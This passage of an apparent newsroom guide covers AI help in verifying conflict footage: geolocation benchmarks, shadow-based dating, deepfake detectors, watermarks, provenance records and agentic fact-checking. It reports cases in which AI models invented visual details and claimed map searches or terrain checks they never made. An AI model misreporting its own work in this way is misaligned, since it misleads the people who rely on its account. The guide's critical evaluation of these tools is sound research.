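Public chatbots can't wait for a person to approve every answer, but they can show the user the stored claim, its date and a link to the fact-check, and ask whether this is the claim the user meant. That makes the match a suggestion (level 1), although some users will read only the verdict. If the bot gives only the verdict (level 4), the desk should restrict it to near-exact copies of the stored claim.

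## Locating and dating images

If no earlier fact-check answers the claim, the desk has to establish where and when the video was filmed. AI has improved at this unusually fast. In mid-2025 only a few models could locate a holiday photograph better than an ordinary image search, and by late 2026 some could get within a few hundred metres. But AI has improved mostly at proposing a location, and the desk still has to prove that the location is right before publishing.

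### From clues to a confirmed place

An investigator begins by looking for clues in the picture, such as the script on signs, the side of the road people drive on, the shape of the electricity poles, the plants and the hills. Each clue rules out part of the map. Once the remaining area is small enough, the investigator proposes particular spots, perhaps by looking up a shop name or scanning satellite pictures for a street with the right bend. The investigator then compares fixed features in the picture, such as junctions, rooflines and ridges, with satellite or street-level pictures of each spot. Bellingcat's *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence* teaches investigators to build and test hypotheses in this way instead of relying on intuition.

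Comparing a photograph with its claimed location has long exposed false claims. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the explorer Frederick Cook, who claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali in 1906 and offered a photograph he said showed the summit. Geolocation later placed the photograph on a different mountain. Proposing Denali took no skill because Cook had already named it, but only a match against the terrain could show whether he was right.

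A wrong proposal wastes a few minutes of an investigator's time, but a wrong confirmation goes into the article. The two steps also require different abilities, because proposing a place is easier with a rough knowledge of what streets look like in every country, while confirming it requires looking very carefully at a single street.

### Working out the date

Investigators usually date an image by narrowing the period in which it could have been taken. The first copy found online gives the latest possible time. A building in the background can give the earliest, because the image can't predate its construction. Weather records can then rule out days within that period, such as days without rain if the street is wet.

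Shadows can narrow the hour. If an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* on level ground, the sun's elevation *e* above the horizon follows from tan *e* = *h*/*s*. That elevation depends on the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (how far north or south of the equator it stands, which changes through the year) and the hour angle *H*, which is zero at solar noon and changes by 15 degrees an hour:

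sin *e* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*.

Suppose Dorvana lies at 35° north, the video appeared on 10 October, and a 3-metre signpost in it casts a 4.2-metre shadow. The sun's elevation is then about 35.5°, which on that date fits either 9:30 or 14:30 in solar time. The shadow's direction shows which is right, since it points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon. Misjudging the shadow's length by 10% changes the estimated time by about a quarter of an hour. Assuming the wrong date causes a larger error. On 10 November, the same shadow length would fit about 10:50.

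The sun also follows nearly the same path on 3 March, but the half-built apartment building in the background wasn't there yet.

Ordinary software does this arithmetic reliably. Measuring a shadow in a shaky video and being sure that the ground is level are harder, and there is little evidence on how well AI does either. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, wrote in April 2025 that LLMs had improved dramatically since 2023 at locating and dating images, but he gave no figures in the remark quoted by Willison (2025). He compared the change to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, where the cook still has to check the result.

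### How close the models get

In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate 25 unpublished photographs from its staff's holidays, for a total of 500 trials. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, an image search tool, and the rest did worse. Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models and 20 of the photographs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, so a desk has to retest after every model change. Most models made something up at some point, and even the best sometimes confidently named the wrong place.

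One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models recognised the country but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. The wheel at Scheveningen stands on a pier, so anyone who compared the surroundings could have quickly rejected that answer. The GPT-5 models chose a beach in France.

These results are now out of date. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, October 2026) reports Bellingcat's newest test, which used 52 unpublished photographs, many of them harder than before, and allowed each model one set of coordinates per photograph. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. No model came close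 to finding the exact spot every time.

How useful it is to locate an image to within 25 kilometres depends on what the desk already knows. The Dorvana video arrived with a town in its caption, so a model with that accuracy mainly helps to test the caption. For this test, the desk should withhold the caption from the model, and should investigate if the model's answer is a town in another country. Finding the street requires accuracy to within a kilometre, where the models are weakest.

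Common scoring methods hide this weakness. Many tests borrow the points system of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a scene from Google Street View and guess where it is. Outsiders have worked out that a guess *d* kilometres from the right place earns about

5,000 × exp(−10*d* / 14,917) points.

In the game, a guess that is 500 metres off earns 4,998 points and one that is 5 kilometres off earns 4,983. That difference hardly matters in play, but in an investigation a 5-kilometre error can put the camera in the wrong town. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 50 kilometres to 5.

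Averages can also hide large errors. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), tested six tools on ten private photographs from ten countries. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 kilometres but missed three of the ten by more than 25 kilometres. The outlet's fact-checkers had ranked the photographs by difficulty beforehand. The one they ranked easiest showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools came within a kilometre on a Spanish photograph of medium difficulty. Ten photographs, with one attempt at each, are too few to rank the tools reliably, but editors should not rely on an investigator's sense of difficulty to predict when a model will fail.

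The largest recent test supports the same reading. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on 6,000 Flickr photographs without search or other tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7% of the photographs within one kilometre of their true location. Anthropic concluded that models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs, because the best GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometres. But the players worked on different images, from Street View, and could look around the scene. They were also playing against a clock, while an investigator may spend two days on one video.

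### When a model can look around

Two newer benchmarks let models explore. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small models, so it would be a poor guide to the strongest ones, but it measures how exploration helps.

In one test, models could turn and move through 1,200 Street View scenes in 100 cities, taking at most eight actions before a final guess. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometres, compared with 118.5 kilometres when it had only four fixed views from the starting point. Investigators can't move through the scene in a video, but they can give the model frames from the whole clip instead of one still.

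Gemini's median error was 5 kilometres, but its mean error was more than 900, so some guesses must have been thousands of kilometres off. Across the models, 52% to 81% of guesses had the right country, but only 14% to 50% had the right city. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience named the right city 7% of the time, so the models beat amateurs, but this result does not show how they compare with investigators. Mukherjee and colleagues also found large differences in accuracy between developed and developing regions.

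*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 282 tasks, including 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or 70 kilometres. Counting only the better guess gives the humans an advantage, but they had only a minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps.

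Nearly half of the models' attempts at those rounds scored zero, mostly because the model gave no answer. That may be why Fable 5 averaged only 2,821 points here even though Bellingcat ranked Fable among the best. Any guess earns points in the game, so declining to answer lowers the score, but an investigator would much rather have no answer than a confident wrong one.

*Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates photographs without an LLM. It compares a new photograph with an index of about four million Flickr photographs whose coordinates are known, retrieves a shortlist and re-ranks it, partly by checking street-level pictures taken near each candidate. It then returns the coordinates of the top-ranked photograph. The system outperformed earlier methods on three standard tests. It gives the same answer each time and can run on investigators' own computers,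 which suits confidential material. Investigators can compare the new photograph with the match, though a match taken nearby may show none of the same buildings. The system can only return places in its index.

### Why the model's reasons are not proof

Most LLMs will give reasons for a location if asked, and these often look like an investigator's notes. Talreja and colleagues tested how closely such explanations resemble those of human experts. Three expert GeoGuessr players, one of them the reigning world champion, wrote 800 explanations of how they located 500 scenes. The researchers then had models locate the same scenes and explain their answers, and used another LLM to score how well each explanation agreed with an expert's.

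Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2% of the scenes, within the experts' range of 90.0% to 97.3%. Its explanations scored 43.4 out of 100. The benchmark for that score is 56.7, which the experts scored against one another, because two people can rely on different clues. An LLM given the country and city but not the picture scored 18.1, and Llama 3.2, a small model given the pictures, scored 24.0.

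The scoring compared texts and did not use the photographs, so it can't measure how often models invent details. But when the researchers read low-scoring explanations, they found that even the best models had described road signs and buildings that were not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and cited a Google Maps search as confirmation, though it had no access to Google Maps. The models also tended to start from a conclusion and supply the reasons afterwards.

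A model can give a wrong reason for a right answer, and the error may be hard to notice. Suppose a model concludes that a video was filmed in the town of Dorvana and mentions a tiled dome behind the shops. The video shows no dome, but Dorvana has one, and the model has learned what the town looks like. An investigator who looks for the dome on a map will find it and feel reassured, but finding it there is no evidence that the video was filmed in Dorvana.

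Investigators have to check each reason a model gives for a location against the picture first, then against the map. The reason also has to distinguish the proposed place from others. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, describe a photograph of Marzamemi, in Sicily, that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed in Lebanon with one prompt and in Crete with another. Its reasons included palm trees, small boats and flat roofs, which can be found in both places. In another case, the model matched a crow and some lampposts to the wrong park in Milan. The layout of the pond and the fences would have ruled that park out.

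More capable models may explain themselves better, but the problem remains. In the November 2026 test by 澎湃新闻, models reported using map tools they could not fully operate, and ChatGPT later acknowledged that it had not matched the terrain in Google Earth. If an agent did consult a satellite picture, the desk should ask for that picture and compare it by hand.

*GeoGuesser Bench* also provides direct evidence that naming a place and inspecting it are different skills. It includes 80 tasks in which a model has to find, read or count objects near its starting point, which is close to what confirming a location requires. The best models got 35.0% right. GPT-5.4 came third on one set of location tasks but tied for eighteenth on these inspection tasks.

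### How one mistake leads to the next

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked for the location, date and source of each. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, were right on all three. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was right on all three in just over a quarter of its answers. The chatbots were most accurate on location, then date, then photographer.

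Much of this failure came from how the chatbots searched. News sites had published all the photographs, so a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture, would have led a fact-checker to the credits. Most of the chatbots searched for a written description of the photograph instead. In one case, the photograph showed earthquake damage in Morocco, but a search for a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling led to shelling in Ukraine. Current models that can search by image would probably do better, but the simplest precaution is still to run a reverse image search first.

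Grok identified the Spanish number plate in a photograph of floods in Valencia, but gave the location as Venice because someone in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. A wrong location often led chatbots to the wrong date and photographer too. Most of the chatbots correctly identified the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo, but mistook him for an earlier pope and so gave the wrong date.

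Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same weakness in models that could explore. Further exploration did little to correct a wrong first guess, and the average error stopped falling after about five actions. 澎湃新闻 points out that searching can make matters worse, because a model with the wrong candidate keeps collecting material that supports it. When an investigator rejects a model's candidate, starting a new conversation is probably better than asking the model to try again in the old one.

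### What the tests leave out

The test photographs mostly show intact places, and the people who took them were not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic removed pictures whose location nobody could identify, such as close-ups, but an investigator can't choose the evidence this way.

War changes the features that a match relies on. A shell may have destroyed the roofline in the video, or the latest satellite picture may show a cleared site where the shops stood. The desk then needs pictures from shortly before the strike and must rely on what survives, such as the street plan, foundations and hills. None of these benchmarks measures how well a model performs on images of ruined streets.

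Cropping also removes clues. Mao and colleagues tested a mild version by cutting every view to its top or bottom half. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. Both models could still rotate the view, which is impossible with a vertical phone clip trimmed to ten seconds.

Many conflicts also take place where Google has few street pictures. Mao and colleagues note that Street View is scarce or absent in mainland China and in much of Russia and Africa. Benchmarks built from Street View can't include those places, and investigators working there have to match ground-level images with overhead ones.

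Deception is the most serious omission. Somebody who wants to pass off old footage can mirror it, crop out a landmark or add a shop sign in the right language. A planted sign can mislead a chatbot about the country, just as a T-shirt can by accident. The reference pictures may be false too. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had covered with copied squares of fake trees on Yandex Maps. Pictures from other providers showed the buildings. For anything sensitive, the desk should compare pictures from at least two providers.

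### From three candidates to one street

Suppose the desk gives a model six frames of the Dorvana video, without the caption, and asks for three candidate locations. An investigator writes down the fixed features visible in the video before reading the answer, because it is easy to see a resemblance once someone has suggested a place.

The street bends right just after the pharmacy. A narrow alley separates the second and third shops before it. A water tower rises above the roofs to the left of the bend, and across the street, outside stairs climb the end wall of a two-storey house. The investigator then checks each candidate location against satellite pictures and any available street-level photographs.

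| Feature in the video | Market street in another town | Street by Dorvana's bus station | Block beside Dorvana's market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street bends right after the pharmacy | No, it bends left | Yes | Yes |
| Alley between second and third shops | Yes | No, the row is continuous | Yes |
| Water tower to the left of the bend | No tower | Tower on the right | Yes |
| Outside stairs on the house opposite | Cannot see | No | Yes |

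The model ranked the other town first, citing its pharmacy and a tiled dome, but the video contains no dome. The left-hand bend there would fit only if the footage were mirrored, and the investigator rules this out by checking that the shop signs in the video read normally. The street by the bus station has a pharmacy, a matching bend and a water tower, but the tower is on the wrong side. Someone who only counted landmarks might have accepted this street. Relative positions are much harder to match by chance than a list of objects.

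Only the block beside the market has all four features. The investigator can now work out where the camera stood. In the video, the corner of the pharmacy lines up with one leg of the water tower, so the camera was somewhere on the line through those two points on the map. The edge of the alley lines up with a chimney behind it, which gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.

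This establishes where the person filming stood, but one camera gives only the direction of the smoke, which could be 100 metres behind the shops or a kilometre away. To find where the smoke rose, the desk needs a second video from another position or a satellite picture that shows the damage.

The number of matching features needed to confirm a location depends on how many places were searched. Suppose each feature has a 1 in 20 chance of fitting a wrong street. Three independent features would then all fit by chance in about one wrong street out of 8,000. That is convincing if the desk has compared three candidates. But if software has scanned 10,000 streets for the best fit, about one wrong street will match on all three, so the desk should look for five features. With five, the expected number of wrong matches falls to about 0.003. Features that tend to occur together, such as palm trees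 and flat roofs, should count as one. If a model proposed the place because certain features matched, the best test uses other features.

One clear contradiction outweighs several matches unless the investigator can explain it, for example by showing that builders walled off the missing alley last year. If the investigator rules out every candidate, the location remains unconfirmed. A failed search is not evidence that the caption is false.

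### How far to delegate each step

Proposing a location suits level 1. If finding the street by hand takes three hours and checking a suggestion takes ten minutes, asking a model saves time on average as long as more than one suggestion in 18 leads to the right street. At level 3, the desk can also let a model sort a large collection by country, if people use the labels only to decide what to look at first.

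An investigator still has to confirm a location by seeing each fixed feature both in the original footage and at the proposed spot. Software can fetch the satellite pictures, place them beside the frames and mark possible matches, with a person checking every match (level 2). If the location supports an accusation, a second investigator should repeat the comparison without knowing which candidate the first one chose.

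To help date an image, a model can suggest which shadows, buildings or weather records to examine, again at level 1. Ordinary software can calculate the sun's position, but a person should measure the shadow, check the assumed date and confirm when the building in the background was built.

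## Deciding whether an image, video or recording is authentic

Matching the Dorvana video to a real street doesn't prove that a camera recorded the smoke. A video generator can start from a genuine photograph of the street and add an explosion while leaving the pharmacy, the alley and the water tower in place, so the fake could easily pass a geolocation check. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 16,056 fake clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies with a similar method. They gave nine generators the first frame of a real video and a text description, and each generated the frames that followed.

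Genuine footage can mislead too. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes authentication (where an item came from) from verification (whether it shows what people say it shows). In October 2023, bystanders filmed the aftermath of an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, but according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, the videos couldn't show who was responsible, and several newsrooms' visual investigations contradicted one another.

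The Princeton and NYU guide advises newsrooms to treat tools as parts of a workflow, not as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake". The technical evidence comes from classifiers, which look for traces that generation leaves in the pixels or sound; watermarks, which are hidden signals that some generators add to their output; and signed provenance records, which describe how a file was made and edited.

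### Classifiers in the laboratory and outside it

Developers train a classifier on many genuine and many generated images until it can tell them apart. It learns to detect traces that people rarely notice, such as the regular patterns that some generators leave in fine detail when they enlarge an image. It gives each new image a score, and the tool labels the image "AI-generated" if the score is above a threshold.

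A classifier is less accurate outside the laboratory because developers can train it only on output from generators that already exist, and because compression destroys fine detail. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested face-forgery detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve academic image detectors on recent AI images from a research competition.

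The table gives their results and those of Liang and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of genuine items it accepts. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 50% on both.

| Study | Detectors and new material | Earlier benchmarks | New material |
|---|---|---|---|
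| Yang and colleagues | One face-forgery detector, social media clips | 99% accuracy | 69% accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | The detector with the best earlier average, circulated images | 95.0% balanced accuracy | 60.6% balanced accuracy |
| Liang and colleagues | Seven video detectors, AI videos of crises | 67.6–98.6% AUC | 43.9–57.3% AUC |
| von Stryk and Keuper | Twelve image detectors, recent AI images | 85–100% AUC, where published | 42–62% AUC |

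The eight general-purpose LLMs that Yu and colleagues tested had an average balanced accuracy of 73.1% on the circulated images, compared with 58.0% for ten conventional detectors. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs. A flag from it is worth following up, though how strongly it suggests a fake also depends on how common fakes are among the images being checked. An answer of "real" is much weaker evidence, because the model also gave it for 40% of the fakes.

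Some of the LLMs' success came from reading the post around the image. When the researchers cropped 126 posts down to the image, the LLMs caught 12.8 percentage points fewer fakes on average, while conventional detectors caught 5 points more. The LLMs' largest drop, nearly 45 points, came on 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. LLMs also used background information about events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such information won't help with an airstrike that happened this morning, and a model could reject a genuine video because the event seems unlikely.

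Commercial tools can be good on still images, but those tested on videos did poorly. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested several in September 2025 on political images and videos that had circulated since 2018. Reality Defender was right on 93.5% of the images, although its results imply that it wrongly flagged four of the 32 genuine ones as fake. The three commercial tools tested on the videos were right between 44.5% and 77.3% of the time. Always answering "fake" would have been right 81.5% of the time, because most of the videos were fake. The results imply that AI or Not wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos, while Hive wrongly flagged only three but accepted 93 of the 141 fakes. The companies update these tools, so current versions may do better.

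The evidence on audio is older. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) included 56.5 hours of audio from 2024, and the AUC of open-source audio detectors was 48% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic analysts. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung adjusted the training of a free detector and raised its accuracy on the same benchmark's images to 81%, compared with 82% for the leading commercial tool (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025). A desk with technical staff may not need to pay for a detector, but it will still need evidence beyond the detector's result.

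### False alarms on genuine photographs

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a small test of how often detectors flag genuine photographs as fake. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war through five commercial detectors. Ten of the 75 answers (13%) were false alarms. ScamAI produced six of them, ZeroGPT three, and Hive and Sightengine none. The head of ZeroGPT told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

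The false-alarm rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve detectors on up to 9,115 real smartphone photographs. They set each threshold at the point where misses and false alarms were equally common on a chosen test set. With a threshold based on images from an old type of generator, a detector called UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the photographs, but it would have missed nearly all modern fakes. With a threshold based on modern AI images, it flagged 39.1%, and the twelve detectors ranged from 17% to 91%. Almost none of the photographs came from phones released since 2021, which process images more heavily, so the rate for current phones is unknown.

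A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance that an image is fake. Like Pablo Hernández of Maldita.es, reporters at the workshop had little use for percentages and preferred a plain answer (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, *Holding the Line*, 2026). But a plain "fake" from the same detector would be no more reliable, and it would hide how close the score was to the threshold.

### What sharing does to a file

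Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as people share it. They re-encoded each clip, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames a second and added an invented news badge. Two AI-video detection models trained by other researchers, tested in five configurations, caught 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. Adding the badge to re-encoded clips cut detection from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though the badge left the scene unchanged.

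Subtitles and retouching also cause errors. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a detector's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 73.4% when they added subtitles. With another detector, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine images classified as fake from 27.1% to 39.3%, and brightening faces raised the share of forgeries classified as real from 21.7% to 35.0%.

Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that JPEG compression can significantly reduce detectors' performance. Lin and colleagues found that further compression or blurring made little difference to most detectors, probably because platforms had already processed the test files. Both results are good reason to look for the earliest copy, since later compression may have removed the traces a detector needs.

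### Small changes to real photographs

Malachy Browne of *The New York Times* told the Reuters Institute in 2026 how easy it has become to "repurpose real images with a twist", and predicted that verifying visuals and audio would become "extremely challenging". Emily Tripp of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in conflicts, told Columbia Journalism Review that investigators "might have to be a little bit more imaginative".

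Tests with altered photographs support Browne's concern. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 detectors and LLMs tested accepted both versions as real. One edited photograph, meant to prove that a fire hazard outside a shop was gone, had two parked vehicles removed, and none of the 24 could tell it from the original. Most of such an image is genuine, so a classifier that gives the whole picture a single score may miss the edit. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also reports that a detector did worse on partly edited images than on fully generated ones.

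Detectors can also be too sensitive to harmless edits. Blachez and colleagues had AI tools improve the lighting and blur the background in their 15 photographs, then made separate versions with edits that changed the meaning, such as adding a missile hitting a ship. AI or Not caught all 15 of the serious edits, but it also flagged 87% of the cosmetic ones. Sightengine flagged 27% of the cosmetic edits but caught only five of the serious ones. An investigator therefore can't tell from an "AI-generated" result alone whether an edit changed a photograph's meaning.

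It can also be hard to tell a cosmetic edit from a serious one. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, someone used AI to sharpen a grainy frame from a genuine video. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the sharpened version thought it was a weapon. AI enhancement can add details that the camera never recorded, so investigators shouldn't use an enhanced image to identify an object.

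Using several detectors helps less than one might expect, because they often disagree and can make the same mistakes. The five tools in the NewsGuard test agreed on only ten of 45 images. At least three-quarters of the detectors and LLMs that Yu and colleagues tested accepted 222 of the 600 fakes as real.

### Watermarks

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a signal that software can detect but people can't see or hear. According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026), the company had added SynthID to more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026.

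Finding a watermark can quickly settle part of a case. In July 2026, a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that detection tools exposed it by finding an invisible watermark.

The watermark shows that someone used a participating tool, but not what they changed. If an editor brightens a genuine frame of the Dorvana video with such a tool, the new copy may carry the same mark as a fabricated image of an airstrike. Someone who wants to discredit the video could do this deliberately, then present the marked copy as proof that AI generated the video. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Lavista Ferres, Poursabzi and colleagues, lists such "reversal" attacks among the threats to these methods. Comparing the marked copy with an earlier one can expose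 the deception.

A missing watermark doesn't show whether an image is authentic. The image may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark, or it may have had a watermark that software can no longer read because someone processed the file.

### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording how a file was made. A participating camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record, called a manifest, of the device and any edits. Editing software updates the manifest or adds another. If someone changes the file without adding a valid new signature, the signature check fails. These records, which the coalition calls Content Credentials, can also declare that AI made or modified an image. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces guidance on doing this.

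An unbroken record of a file's history from the camera to the investigator is good evidence of authenticity, but few files arrive with one, because platforms often strip it with the rest of the metadata. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose own software removed these records when it imported photographs. The supplier had to fix this, and the organisation's publishing system still removes the records before readers see the pictures.

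People who film abuses may have good reasons to avoid C2PA provenance records. A record can reveal where a source was standing, and an authoritarian government could use it to track a reporter. Some newsrooms therefore give photographers in hostile places devices without C2PA. If editors treated a missing record as suspicious, they would be especially likely to doubt footage from the witnesses in greatest danger.

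Even a valid record can't show that a caption describes the scene accurately, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a picture on a screen, just as it signs any other.

### When people dismiss true evidence

People responsible for an attack benefit if the public believes footage of it is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. In 2021 Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, warned that authoritarian regimes could use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine smartphone footage of state violence, including in Myanmar. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes such denials as a standard feature of modern conflict.

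When a detector wrongly flags authentic footage as AI-generated, people who deny that the footage is real appear to have scientific support. In 2026, after false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister posted a video of himself in a café. Users shared a result from the detector Hive that put the probability that the video was AI-generated at 96.9%. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed the video was authentic, and that a filter or light edit had probably caused the detector's error.

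People also use unsound forensic analysis to claim that photographs are fake. anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, describe photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X posted "heatmaps" as evidence that the pictures were probably AI-generated. Experts who examined the heatmaps thought they looked wrong, and one believed that AI had produced them. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, which was much better evidence than any heatmap. In another case, an account claimed in a thread with more than 600,000 views that a *New York Times* photograph was fabricated. It had run a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, which measures the screenshot's compression and reveals nothing about the original photograph.

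A desk that accepts a fake may blame someone for an attack that never happened, but publication gives other people a chance to find the mistake. If it rejects a real video, it may drop the story, leaving others nothing to correct. The witness loses credibility, and investigators may stop looking for victims. If the desk publicly calls the video fake, those responsible for the attack can quote it.

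People make this mistake without software too. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues labelled real videos as generated in 22.8% of their judgements. An editor's feeling that a video looks artificial is not enough reason to reject it. If the desk can't establish where a video came from, it should say it couldn't confirm the video, and call a video "fake" only when it can show what someone invented or changed.

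### An order of work

The desk should begin with evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. For the Dorvana video, the work could run as follows.

1. **Find the earliest copy.** An investigator searches for frames from the video with ordinary reverse image search, since chatbots did badly at tracing photographs in the Tow Center test, and asks the channel where it got the clip.
2. **Contact the uploader, if this is safe for them.** The investigator asks for the original file and anything else filmed that morning. Someone who was there can often supply the seconds before and after the clip, and describe what lies outside the frame.
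3. **Look for other footage of the event.** A clip from a roof across town should show the same column of smoke from another side. The investigator also checks that the two uploaders are independent, because one person can generate several matching videos.
4. **Examine the detail that supports the claim.** If the smoke is what matters, the investigator compares it frame by frame across the copies and with the other footage. For a still photograph, an unedited original is the best comparison.
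5. **Check for watermarks and signed records.** The investigator uses the earliest copy and notes which tool or device any mark identifies, without drawing a conclusion from a missing one.
6. **Run the detectors last.** The investigator writes down a provisional judgement first, so that a score doesn't influence it. The detectors should get the earliest copy, never a screenshot, and the desk should record each tool's version and score.

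Suppose a detector gives the video an 80% probability of being AI-generated, but the witness has sent the original file and an independent clip from a roof shows the same smoke. The desk should trust the footage and keep the score in its notes, in case someone later uses it to attack the story. Suppose instead the detector gives only 5%, but the account that posted the video has vanished and nobody else in a busy market seems to have filmed the explosion. The low score doesn't justify publishing the video. The lack of other footage doesn't prove it's fake either, because the authorities may have cut off the internet.

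### The level of delegation

Detectors belong at level 1. A high score can prompt an investigator to look harder at a file, but a person has to establish whether it is authentic. At level 3, a desk with thousands of files can use scores to decide which to examine first, as long as it also checks a sample of the low-scoring ones and never discards a file because of its score.

Software can read watermarks and check signatures at level 2, while a person decides what each result means for the claim. No tool should label evidence "real" or "fake" without review (level 4).

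## Gathering evidence and judging whether a claim is true

By now the desk may have established that the Dorvana video is genuine and shows smoke beside the market on the morning of 10 October, but not what caused the smoke. Copies of the video now carry a longer caption, "Airstrike on the market in Dorvana kills 14". An investigator can paste that sentence into an AI agent and get a verdict with links within minutes. The best agents can save hours of work this way, but a check with a serious mistake may read just as well as a sound one.

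### How an agent runs a check

The agent splits the claim into parts it can check separately: something exploded at the market, an aircraft caused the explosion, it happened on 10 October, and 14 people died. It searches for evidence on each part, opens the pages that look useful and picks out the relevant passages. Then it weighs them and either searches again or writes a verdict with links.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind. At each turn, the model can search, visit a page or stop and give a verdict, and it can use its tools up to 30 times. The model trained for the paper used about seven searches and two page visits per claim. It chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. "Conflicting evidence" means credible sources disagree and nothing settles the matter. "Not enough information" means only that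 the model found too little, so the claim may still be true.

In this design, the main model sees only summaries of web pages, which a separate model writes for the question at hand, so it misses any qualification that a summary leaves out. The search tool also drops any page whose publication date it can't establish. This keeps later evidence out of the test, but a desk that copied the design would miss a hospital's undated list of casualties.

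### Where each step fails

The errors in this table are invented, but each is a kind that agents can make.

| Step | An error in the Dorvana check | How a person can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the claim | The agent checks the place, the date and the deaths, but not whether an aircraft was involved | List the parts of the claim before reading the agent's list |
| Searching | It finds six articles, and all of them rely on the first post | Trace each article back and count the separate origins |
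| Selecting passages | It quotes "14 dead" from a hospital statement and omits "since Monday" | Read the text around the quotation |
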